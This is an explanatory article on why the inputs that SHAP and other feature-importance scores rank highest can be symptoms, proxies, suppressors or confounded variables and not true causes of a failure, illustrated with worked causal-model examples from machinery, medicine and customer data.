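# Why the variable that best predicts a failure may not be its cause

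## What does an importance score measure, and what does a diagnosis ask?

Root cause analysis is the search for the origin of a failure, such as a clogged part, wrong setting or bad batch, that someone must correct before the system works again. Engineers do it in factories and data centers, and it can be slow. *The PetShop Dataset* (Hardt, Orchard and colleagues, 2023) describes on-call engineers at large online services who may look through hundreds of metrics and terabytes of logs before they understand what went wrong.

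When a machine records many measurements, an analyst may look for the cause of a failure by training a predictor, a model that estimates from the measurements whether a failure is occurring or about to occur. The analyst then computes an importance score for each input, which measures how much the predictor relies on it, and, as a shortcut, treats the input with the highest score as the cause. Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis* and found that feature-importance methods, especially SHAP, were the most widely used way of explaining such models. Some of this work does not distinguish the ranking from the diagnosis. For example, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021), on rotating machinery, uses "root cause analysis" to mean presenting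 the ranked list of inputs to a specialist.

The variables with the highest importance scores can be effects of a fault rather than its cause. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that has served as a test case since 1993. Its neural network identifies the type of fault from 53 measurements and control settings. In one fault, the disturbance lies in the temperature of the cooling water that enters the reactor's heat exchanger. The network recognized this fault with 99% accuracy, and the highest normalized SHAP scores went to the reactor's temperature (5.74) and the reactor's cooling-water valve (4.00). No other input scored above 0.65. When the incoming water is too warm, the reactor heats up and the control system adjusts the valve, so both variables are effects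 of the fault. The inlet temperature was not among the 53 inputs, so it could not receive a score.

Gravanis and colleagues present the scores mainly as a guide to the part of the plant where a fault began. Here the scores would correctly lead an engineer to the reactor's cooling circuit, but the valve itself was working and did not need replacing.

### How a Shapley value divides up a prediction

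A predictor is a rule that uses measured values to estimate something else. Training adjusts the rule until its estimates come close to the outcomes in past records, and this procedure does not depend on which variable causes which. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues call this a prediction task in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which one of SHAP's creators co-wrote. The estimate only has to be close to the outcome on data like the training data, and a simple correlation can help with that. In a causal task, the analyst wants to know whether changing an input would change the outcome.

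An importance score can be local or global. A local score measures how much an input contributed to one prediction, such as a model's rating of a particular truck as likely to break down. A global score measures how much the model relies on an input across a whole set of cases. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), a study of heavy Scania trucks, describes the usual way to get global scores from local ones, which is to add up the absolute values of each input's local scores across all samples and rank the inputs by their totals. If the signs were kept, an input that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half could score zero. An input that matters only in a rare kind of breakdown may have the largest local score for that breakdown and still rank low globally.

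SHAP computes local scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In their use the players are the inputs, and the gain is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. One starts with no input known, reveals the inputs one at a time, and notes how far each shifts the expected prediction. The size of a shift can depend on what came before, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the rule as

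φ_i = (1 / M!) · Σ_R ( v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) )

Here φ_i is the score of input i, M is the number of inputs, and R runs over all M! orders of the inputs. S_R is the set of inputs that come before i in order R, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S have known values.

Suppose, for example, that a predictor returns 1 when two switches are both on and 0 otherwise, and that each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The average prediction is 0.25. When both switches are on, the prediction is 1, which is 0.75 above the average. Revealing that the first switch is on raises the expected prediction from 0.25 to 0.5 if the second is still unknown, and from 0.5 to 1 if the second is already known to be on. The first switch's Shapley value is the mean of these two increases, 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. The second switch has the same value, so together they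 account for the full 0.75.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and a baseline term add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem leaves the choice of v open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so somebody still has to decide what "not knowing" an input means.

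Chen and colleagues describe two versions of the score, which treat unknown inputs differently. The observational version averages over the values that the unknown inputs tend to take when the known inputs have their current values. It spreads credit among correlated inputs, including ones that the model does not use, and they call it true to the data. The interventional version, which they call true to the model, breaks the link between known and unknown inputs, so an input that the model does not use always scores zero. The worked example below uses the interventional version. For a linear predictor, this score is the input's weight times its value minus its mean, with the subtraction done first.

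### What a causal model adds

In this made-up example, a blocked cooling filter (B) raises a motor's temperature (T), the hot motor causes lost output (Y), and lost output sets off alarms (A). Each variable measures a departure from normal, so 0 is ordinary and a high value is bad.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For this machine it is a chain, B → T → Y → A. The temperature is a mediator, because it passes the filter's influence on to the output, and the alarms are a symptom, because the failure itself changes them. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

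- B = N_B
- T = B + N_T
- Y = T + N_Y
- A = Y + N_A

Each noise term N represents everything that affects its variable other than the direct causes in the model. This might include dust in the air for the filter or the weather for the temperature. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. N_B, N_T and N_Y have variance 1, while N_A has variance 0.25, so the alarms follow the lost output closely.

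Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such models in general terms and write each equation with an arrow instead of an equals sign to show the direction of causation. Algebraically, Y = T + N_Y implies T = Y − N_Y, but the second equation is wrong as a causal description of the motor, because making up the lost output on a second machine would not cool the first.

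An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the notation of *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and deletes every arrow into X, leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, do(A = 0) means that someone switches the alarms off. A = 0 replaces the equation for A, the equations for B, T and Y stay the same, and the motor loses as much output as before.

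In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts the questions one can ask such a system into three layers.

**Association** concerns what seeing one variable implies about another, written P(y | x). Someone who sees the alarms at 3 should expect lost output of about 2.77, because high alarms usually result from a real loss.

**Intervention** concerns what happens to y when someone sets x, written P(y | do(x)). If a technician forces the alarms to 3 with a test button, the expected lost output is 0, the ordinary level.

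**Counterfactuals** concern what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different. The notation P(y_x | x′, y′) means the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. Pearl's example is whether an aspirin stopped a particular headache.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) separates the last two layers, which are easy to confuse, by direction in time. Interventional questions are typically about the future, and counterfactual questions about the past. In the motor example, suppose that on one bad day B and T were both 3, and Y was 4 because an unrelated fault added one unit of lost output. An engineer forecasting for the motors in general should expect Y to be 0 on average if B is set to 0. To work out what Y would have been on that particular day, the engineer first recovers the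 noise terms from the readings (N_B = 3, N_T = 0, N_Y = 1), then sets B to 0 and recomputes Y with the same N_T and N_Y, which gives 1. A clean filter would therefore have prevented three of the four units of lost output, but not the one caused by the unrelated fault.

Hardt and colleagues explain that diagnosis can start from any of the layers. Associational methods pick out variables that behaved abnormally at about the same time as the failure and leave an engineer to investigate them, which may be enough when the list is short. But these methods cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from a consequence of it, or from a variable that only shares a common cause (a confounder) with it, and a stricter cut-off does not remove these false leads. Hardt and colleagues hold that the analysis has to move to intervention or counterfactuals to produce a finding that someone can act on.

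More observational data will not show what an intervention would do. Pearl gives the example of a shop owner wondering what would happen if they doubled a price. Past sales took place under other conditions, and customers may react to the new price in ways the records do not contain. Experiments are also limited, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from patients who have already taken it.

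A second machine, in which the alarms drive the lost output, could produce exactly the same records of Y and A as the invented motor. This would happen if A had variance 3.25 and Y were 0.923·A plus independent noise of variance 0.23. In a failure with both variables at 3, resetting the alarms would cut the lost output to 0.23 on the second machine but would not change it on the motor. Recording B and T as well is not enough to determine the direction of causation, because a model with the whole chain reversed can reproduce all four variables equally well.

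Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one layer do not determine the answers to questions in the layers above. They place supervised learning, which trains a predictor on past outcomes, in the association layer. Answering questions in the higher layers requires some causal knowledge from another source, such as a causal graph that an engineer draws from an understanding of the machine.

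### One failure, scored and repaired

Suppose now that the motor fails with B = T = Y = A = 3. An analyst has already trained a predictor of Y on the other three variables, with enough data to find the best one possible:

predicted Y = 0·B + 0.2·T + 0.8·A

The alarms get four times the weight of the temperature because the variance of their deviation from the lost output is a quarter of the temperature's. The filter gets no weight because its state adds no information about Y once the temperature is known. For this failure the predictor returns 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is exactly right.

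All the means are 0, so each importance score is the weight times the value. The last column of the table gives the lost output that the causal model predicts if someone resets only that row's variable to 0 and leaves the noise terms unchanged.

| Variable | Value in the failure | Importance score | Lost output after resetting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blockage, B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor temperature, T | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
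| Alarms, A | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |

The variable with the highest score is the only one whose repair achieves nothing, and the blocked filter scores zero. Global scores, which average the size of the score over many readings, have the same problem. They are about 1.15 for the alarms, 0.23 for the temperature and 0 for the filter.

Resetting the temperature also restores the output, so a successful intervention alone is not enough to identify a root cause. Hardt and colleagues add the condition that a root cause has an abnormal value that its own direct causes do not explain. A blockage of 3 produces a temperature of 3, so N_T is 0. The filter has no cause in the model that could explain its value, so N_B is 3. Causal methods use unusually large noise terms like this one to find root causes, as in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026).

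None of this makes the importance scores wrong. They describe the predictor, whereas a diagnosis is about the machine. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that a predictor's inputs do cause its output, inside the computer. Which features cause which outside it is a separate matter. If the analyst types 0 in place of 3 for the alarms, the prediction drops from 3 to 0.6, and the difference is the score of 2.4. But if a technician resets the real alarms to 0, the motor still loses 3 units of output.

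## How can a variable predict a failure best without causing it?

A variable can predict a failure well without causing it if it is a symptom, like the alarms in the motor example. It can also share a cause with the failure, stand in for several causes at once, cancel noise in another input, or be recorded after the failure has happened. Analysts do mistake such variables for causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that published applied papers have taken a higher score to mean that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard scoring method supports that interpretation without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

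### Symptoms and late records

A symptom is caused by the failure, and it can easily predict the failure better than a cause does. Most failures have several causes, each of which accounts for only part of the outcome, while a symptom may respond to little other than the failure.

In a computer system the symptom is often an error message. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how language models misdiagnose cloud failures, calls one type of mistake "confused provenance". In its example, a web service logs an error that occurred in a downstream service, meaning another program that the web service depends on, and the model concludes that the web service is the root cause. The graph is downstream fault → failed request → message in the web service's log, so restarting the web service would not remove the fault. The example doesn't involve an importance score, but a predictor trained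 on error counts could lead an analyst to the same wrong conclusion.

Some fields in a data set exist only because the failure happened. A workshop's note of which part it replaced would predict breakdowns almost perfectly in the data set, but nobody could use it to forecast one because it is written afterwards. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs.

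Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how well information finalized after an outcome can predict it. They trained three kinds of model to identify deaths among 422,534 hospital admissions, 2.0% of which ended in the patient's death. The only inputs were the diagnosis codes for the same stay, which staff finalize after the patient has left. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the models ranked the patient who died as higher risk about 97% of the time. They outperformed published models that used many more kinds of input from the same database.

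The code for a do-not-resuscitate order ranked first in one of the predictors, and the code for palliative care ranked first in another. Doctors usually enter these codes because a patient is already likely to die. Brain death, which also had a high weight, is practically the outcome itself. A leaked field can also describe a real cause, such as cardiac arrest, whose code multiplied the odds of death by about 220 in the third predictor. A field recorded too late can't serve as a warning, but the event it describes may still be a cause.

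This mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, despite warnings in both databases' documentation.

### A shared cause

The code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye, was the 17th most important input to one predictor in the hospital study. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record minor injuries when a patient is stable, so the code marks people who are likely to survive. Injuring a patient's cornea would not improve their chances. The patient's condition is a confounder, because it affects both whether the code is recorded and whether the patient survives.

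A better-known example is C-reactive protein, which predicts heart disease but may not cause it. *C-reactive protein and other markers of inflammation* drew on a study that followed 28,263 apparently healthy postmenopausal women for an average of three years. Of 12 substances in the blood, C-reactive protein was the strongest single predictor of heart attacks, strokes and related events. Women in the top quarter for this protein had 4.4 times the risk of women in the bottom quarter. But *C-reactive protein is a bystander of cardiovascular disease* notes that the protein also tends to be higher in people who smoke or have a high body mass index, and smoking and high body mass index raise the risk of heart disease by other routes. If the protein is only a bystander, a drug that lowered it and nothing else would not prevent heart attacks.

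In real cases like this one, people can argue for years about the true effect. Dillon and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating data for an invented company that wants to know which customers will renew a subscription. The failure here is a lost customer. They generated 10,000 customers from equations they wrote.

The predictor received eight inputs: the discount offered, advertising spending on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. The customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer actually encountered also shaped the data, but the predictor did not receive either variable.

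Dillon and colleagues trained the predictor with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then computed global SHAP scores, which ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the top three inputs. To find the true effects, they ran the simulation again with one input fixed at a chosen value, which is the do-operation in software.

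| Input | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discount, less renewal | Slightly positive | Hidden need for the product |
| Ad spend | More spending, more renewal | Zero | Usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewal | Zero for reporting a bug, negative for meeting one | Hidden need for the product |

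None of the three top inputs has the effect that its scores suggest, and for the discount even the direction is wrong.

Bugs reported and discount both have a hidden confounder. Customers who need the product use it more, meet more bugs, and bother to report them, and they also renew. In the equations, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and each bug a customer meets multiplies the odds of renewal by about 0.98. The predictor has no input for need, so it uses bug reports as a sign of it.

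Customers with less need get larger discounts, because the sales staff offer more to those who seem likely to leave. If everything else stays fixed, raising the discount from zero to 50%, the largest the simulation allows, multiplies the odds of renewal by about 1.2. Raising need by one unit, roughly one standard deviation, multiplies them by 3.5. A big discount therefore helps a little, but it also indicates low need, which reduces the odds of renewal by much more. As a result, larger discounts predict fewer renewals even though they make renewal more likely. A manager who took the scores for causes would cut discounts and lose some customers.

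The predictor did capture one effect well. A better regional economy causes more renewals, and the predictor's scores followed that effect. In the simulation, the economy varies independently of the other inputs and the hidden variables, so its effect on renewals has no confounder.

### A proxy for several causes

Ad spend has a different problem, because every variable relevant to it is among the eight inputs. In the simulation, the company spends more on customers who use the product a lot and on those who have upgraded recently. Usage and recent upgrades also raise renewal, so the graph has two forks, ad spend ← usage → renewal and ad spend ← recent upgrade → renewal.

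Ad spend is calculated as 90% to 99% of monthly usage, plus 1 if the last upgrade was between one and two time units ago, or plus 2 if it was more recent. It therefore combines most of the relevant information about two real causes of renewal into one number. Ad spend adds no information about renewal once a predictor has usage and upgrade time, and with unlimited data and no limit on complexity, the predictor could learn to ignore it. In practice, regularization encourages the predictor to use ad spend.

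Regularization is any method of keeping a model simple so that it does not fit chance patterns in the training data. *XGBoost* (2016), the paper that introduced the program, describes a penalty on complexity that tends to select "simple and predictive functions". Dillon and colleagues also limited each tree to at most two successive questions about a customer, and stopped adding trees once 20 more did not improve results on data held back from training. *Knockoff Boosted Tree for Model-Free Variable Selection* (2020) classifies both the depth limit and early stopping as regularization. The two questions in a tree can be about usage and upgrade time, or one question about ad spend can provide much of the same information and leave the other for something else.

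Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₂, and that a third variable P also equals X₁ + X₂ but has no effect on Y. A linear model can then predict Y perfectly either by adding X₁ and X₂ or by using P alone. A common form of regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for the first rule and 1 for the second, so training puts all the weight on P and none on the two causes. If the penalty is on squared weights instead, the proxy P still gets the largest weight, ⅔, and each cause gets ⅓.

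Dillon and colleagues point out that this mistake is harder to notice than the one about bugs. Nobody would add bugs to please customers, but it sounds reasonable that advertising would retain them, and the company might discover the error only after paying for the ads. The mistake is also easier to correct, because the data include usage and upgrade time. Adjusting for them statistically, for example with double machine learning, correctly showed no evidence that ad spend matters.

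### A suppressor

Symptoms, confounded variables and proxies are all associated with the failure. A suppressor need not be associated with it at all. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes. The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but did not. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Here C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so knowing only how much carbohydrate a patient ate leaves the chance of diabetes at 15%.

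The graph is C → G ← Y. Glucose is a common effect of breakfast and diabetes, also called a collider because two arrows meet there. Two independent causes become associated among cases that have the same value of their common effect. For example, among patients with a high reading of 133, diabetes is less likely in those who ate a large breakfast, which would explain the reading, than in those who ate a small one.

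One patient has a reading of 133 after a breakfast of 85. The equation gives an expected reading of 119 without diabetes and 159 with it. The actual reading is closer to 119, and the chance of diabetes is about 2%. For a patient with the same reading after a breakfast of 35, the expected readings are 99 without diabetes and 139 with it, and the chance of diabetes is about 98%.

A Shapley value includes this comparison because it averages over both orders of the two inputs. If breakfast comes first, the expected prediction stays at 15%, so breakfast contributes 0 points. If glucose comes first, the reading of 133 alone puts the chance of diabetes at 28%, and adding the breakfast of 85 lowers it to 2%, a drop of about 26 points. The average for breakfast is about −13 points, which accounts for practically all of the 13-point difference between this patient's risk and the average. For the patient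 with the small breakfast, the same calculation assigns about +35 points to breakfast, as if eating too little had helped to cause the diabetes.

These are observational Shapley values, but the interventional version has the same problem. A good predictor uses breakfast because subtracting 0.4·C from the glucose reading removes the part that came from food. The best linear predictor gives glucose a positive weight and breakfast a negative one, so breakfast gets a score under either version. The negative weight corrects for food, so it would be a mistake to read it as a health benefit of breakfast.

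Conditioning on a common effect can also make a real cause look protective. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the chance of diabetes, and both affect glucose and average blood sugar. Among patients with similar readings, a high body mass index partly explains the reading, so diabetes is less likely. The Shapley values for high body mass index were negative overall, although on its own it predicted more diabetes.

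Suppressors also occur outside medicine. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), parts of a photograph's background that show the lighting could act as suppressors, because a model can use them to correct the rest of the picture. If a model is trained to find cracks in photographed components, its importance map might then highlight an undamaged patch of background wall.

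The problem extends beyond Shapley values. *Feature salience* (2026), which Haufe co-wrote, cites theoretical and experimental work in which many popular scoring methods gave importance to suppressors. It warns that anyone who uses such scores to choose an intervention will get false positives and try changes that cannot work. The scores also fail to separate suppression from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an irrelevant mark instead of the thing it should recognize. A watermark on a photograph, for example, can get a high score whether the model uses it as a suppressor or as a shortcut.

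### What a high Shapley value implies about the causal graph

These examples leave open whether a high score carries any causal information. Ma and Tourani (2020) partly answered this question mathematically in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*. They used a global score based on predictive performance. For each subset of the inputs, they took the performance of the best predictor that uses only that subset. They then used the Shapley value to divide the full set's performance among the inputs.

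In their first example, three independent causes A, B and C all affect the outcome T. They also all affect a fourth variable, S:

- T = A + B + C + noise
- S = A + B + C + separate noise

All three causes and both noise terms have the same variance. S neither affects T nor depends on it. Ma and Tourani measured performance by the share of the variation in T that a linear predictor explains. Any one cause alone explains 0.25, while S alone explains 0.5625 because it contains information about all three causes. When the variables are added to the predictor one at a time, S raises the share explained by 0.5625 if it is added first, about 0.333 if second, 0.125 if third and nothing if last. These four values average 0.255, while the same calculation gives each true cause only 0.165.

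S gets its high score from the smaller predictors, which lack at least one cause. A predictor that includes A, B and C doesn't need S, so it would give S a weight of zero and therefore an interventional score of zero. But analysts rarely measure every cause. If C is missing from the data, adding S to A and B raises the explained share from 0.5 to 0.625, so even the best available predictor relies on S.

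In the second example, C causes A and B, which each directly cause T. T is likely when A and B have the same value and unlikely when they differ, so predicting T from A or B alone is barely better than guessing. A predictor that uses only A is right 52.5% of the time. C largely determines the combination of A and B, so a predictor that uses only C is right 82.35% of the time. One that uses both A and B is right 90% of the time, and adding C doesn't improve it. Yet C scores 0.219, more than the combined 0.181 for the two direct causes.

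A high score for C could be useful in a diagnosis, since C is a real cause and lies further upstream. But S in the first example has a high score for a similar reason: it summarizes several direct causes. Changing C would change the outcome and changing S would not, and the scores do not distinguish the two. Ma and Tourani call the two examples possibility results. The examples prove that the mismatch can occur, but do not establish how often it does in real data.

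Ma and Tourani also proved that a variable with no path to the outcome gets a score of zero, provided that the predictors are as good as the data allow and that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. A nonzero score for a variable therefore means that some path connects it to the outcome, but the arrows along that path may point in any direction. In the glucose example, the path from breakfast to diabetes runs through their common effect.

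The separate contributions that a Shapley value averages are more informative than their average. A direct cause or direct effect of the outcome improves the prediction whatever other inputs the predictor already has. A variable is therefore neither if there is at least one subset of the other variables to which it adds nothing. This test would rule out S in the first example, because S adds nothing to A, B and C together. The test cannot distinguish a direct cause from a direct effect, because both add to every subset.

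If one variable contains all of a second variable's information about the outcome, and more, it always gets the higher score. In the motor, the temperature must therefore score higher than the filter when those are the predictor's only two inputs. Along any single chain of causes that leads to a failure, scores likewise fall with distance from the failure, so the variable where the trouble began gets the lowest score.

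## How can the real cause get little or no credit?

The blocked filter started the motor's failure but scored zero because it affected the motor only through temperature, a mediator that the predictor also had as an input. A cause that also acts directly gets some credit, but its score can still greatly understate its effect.

Suppose that wear in a pump (X) causes leakage (M), and that both reduce the flow. Each variable measures a departure from normal, and Y is the lost flow:

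- M = 0.8·X + N_M
- Y = 0.2·X + M

One pump fails with X = 5, M = 4 and Y = 5. Replacing the worn part would also stop the leakage, so it would restore all 5 units. A predictor trained on both inputs learns the second equation, and its interventional scores are 0.2 × 5 = 1 for wear and 4 for leakage. Without a leakage sensor, the best predictor would be Y = X, and wear would score 5. Adding an accurate sensor downstream of wear therefore cuts wear's score by four fifths, although the pump is the same.

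*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) states the general rule that a method that treats the inputs as independent assigns zero to every variable that affects the model's output only indirectly. In this example, the observational version divides the credit more evenly, giving 2.68 to wear and 2.32 to leakage if X and M are normally distributed with variance 1.

### A cause that never varied

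A predictor learns from differences between cases, so it learns nothing about a cause that was the same in all of them. Suppose a factory has only ever used one grease, which breaks down in heat. 30% of the machines fail in the hot hall and none fail in the cool one. The hall gets all the credit, although a better grease would prevent every failure. The grease has a Shapley value of zero, because revealing a value that never changes cannot shift the expected prediction.

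An input that rarely varies can also get little credit, even if its weight is large. Suppose a share p of the machines have a defect, and a linear predictor gives the defect the weight w. The defect's local score is w(1 − p) in machines that have it and −wp in the others, so the average size of the score is 2wp(1 − p). That is 0.5w if half the machines have the defect, but only about 0.02w if 99% of them do. Removing the defect from a machine lowers the predicted risk by w in both cases.

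According to *Modelling morbidity for neglected tropical diseases*, it was difficult in the 1950s to prove that smoking causes lung cancer, partly because so many people in Britain and the United States smoked. Only a fraction of them developed the disease, and a few non-smokers did too.

A cause can also be constant throughout the training data and then change on the day of the failure. If the factory switches to a new supplier whose seals leak, a tree-based predictor trained on the older records has no split on the supplier, so the supplier scores zero even though it caused the failure.

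### Protective responses

Some causes vary a lot and have large effects, but look harmless because people respond to them. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

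Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Extra care for high-risk patients can make the cause of their risk look protective or irrelevant. Suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of those with it. If every asthmatic gets intensive care that cuts the risk by 60%, only 8% of them die, and asthma looks protective. If the care cuts the risk by half, 10% die, and knowing who has asthma doesn't help predict deaths. Either prediction would be correct as long as asthmatics kept getting that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who gets intensive care would put them in danger.

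Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky for patients because nobody could tell what they had learned besides that asthma lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its single weight for asthma was easy to see and correct.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, and used a model that graphs the effect of each input. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same explanation for all three. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimated the size of these effects in pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other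 recorded risk factors, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

The most recent intensive-care data that Lengerich and colleagues examined contain a similar pattern for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels and fell sharply at very high ones, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often.

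Maintenance could have the same effect on machine records. In *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) studied more than 4,000 maintenance contracts. They point out that a service company may know from experience that one type of machine fails often, and may schedule more maintenance for it. If the extra maintenance works, that type fails no more often than the others, and a predictive model gives little weight to its weakness. A manager who then cut the extra maintenance because it looked unnecessary would bring the failures back.

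Statistical adjustment can separate the effect of a machine's weakness from the effect of maintenance only if similar machines received different amounts of maintenance. Vanderschueren and colleagues call this assumption overlap, meaning that every kind of machine had some chance of receiving every maintenance frequency. If the company serviced every weak machine monthly, its records include no weak machine that went without monthly service, just as the factory had no machine with better grease.

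### Near-identical inputs

Suppose an overheated bearing causes failures, and the temperature of its housing follows the bearing's almost exactly. A model can predict failures about equally well from the bearing's temperature, the housing's or a mixture of the two, so the real cause may get all of the credit, half of it or none. Even an equal split can push the real cause down the ranking. If the bearing's effect of 1 is split equally between the two temperatures, each scores 0.5, and an unrelated cause with an effect of 0.6 ranks first.

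In boosted trees, chance can decide which of several correlated inputs gets the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains that each split can use only one input from the group. Later trees fit the remaining errors, so an input that happens to be chosen early keeps an advantage over thousands of rounds.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can have all of the following properties:

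- **Faithful:** one input ranks above another whenever the model gives it a higher global score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** there are no ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce one model that relies more on input j and another that relies more on input k. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. Stability requires j to come first for the second model too, but faithfulness to that model requires k to come first, which is a contradiction.

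Since the argument is so short, its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. It holds when two inputs are interchangeable in the data, because swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that is equally accurate. For inputs that are only similar, Caraker and colleagues propose a test. The analyst trains at least five models with different random seeds, records the difference between the two inputs' global scores in each, and computes

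Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

where M is the number of models. A Z below 1.96 marks the pair as unstable. For example, five differences with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give a Z of about 0.9.

A higher Z is evidence that the average gap is real, but a single model may still reverse the order. Under Caraker and colleagues' formula for this risk, a pair that barely passes the test with five models would be reversed in about 19% of training runs. With 25 models, the test can detect smaller gaps, so a pair that barely passes would be reversed in about 35% of runs.

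Researchers trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard breast cancer data set. Two of the inputs, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the importance ranking changed between runs 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected for interchangeable inputs. Of all 435 pairs of inputs, 162 (37%) changed order more than 10% of the time. Part of this instability came from the data, because each random seed also changed which cases were used to train the model and which were used to calculate the importance scores. With both sets of cases fixed, 102 pairs (23%) still changed order more than 10% of the time.

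Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets, with 20 models for each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order more than 10% of the time. This happened in 40 of the 43 data sets with 20 or more inputs, and in 12 of the 34 with fewer. They summarize the result as a change in the "most important feature", but they counted a data set if any such pair was unstable, wherever it ranked.

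A ranking can be stable even when its variables are correlated. In Lending Club loan data, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much as credit history, and the test found no unstable pairs.

Averaging the scores of many models makes a ranking more stable, but for the perimeter and area of the nuclei, rankings based on averages over 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time. Even a perfectly stable average would not identify which of two inputs is the cause, but an experiment could. Caraker and colleagues calculate that if engineers can change one input without changing the other, the number of trials they need does not depend on how closely the two were correlated before.

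### Causes that matter only together

Suppose a pump casing has two halves, each from maker A or maker B, and leaks if the makers differ. Let X₁ and X₂ be +1 for maker A and −1 for maker B. Then Y = X₁·X₂ is +1 for a sound pump and −1 for a leaking one. If the factory pairs halves at random, with equal numbers from each maker, 50% of the pumps leak whichever maker supplied a given half. Neither X₁ nor X₂ alone predicts leaks, but together they predict every one. An analyst who tested the inputs one at a time would discard both.

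Martin and Haufe use the same formula to argue that single-variable scores are not enough, but they code the inputs as 0 and 1 and wrongly give the single-variable scores as zero. With that coding, each input is informative by itself, like the two switches earlier. Their general point is right, and coding the inputs as +1 and −1 gives scores of exactly zero.

A Shapley value handles the pump better because it splits the credit equally between the two halves, each of which contributes nothing when added first and everything when added second. But this works only if the predictor has learned the combination. A decision tree built one question at a time may miss it, because neither question improves the prediction until the other is in the tree.

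A joint cause can also get little credit because it is common. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) describes a redundant cloud system that fails only if two components are both faulty. The first component is faulty 10% of the time and the second 80%, independently. When both are faulty, repairing either one would end the failure. Yet for a model that predicts failure perfectly, the rare fault has a Shapley value of 0.81 and the common fault only 0.11.

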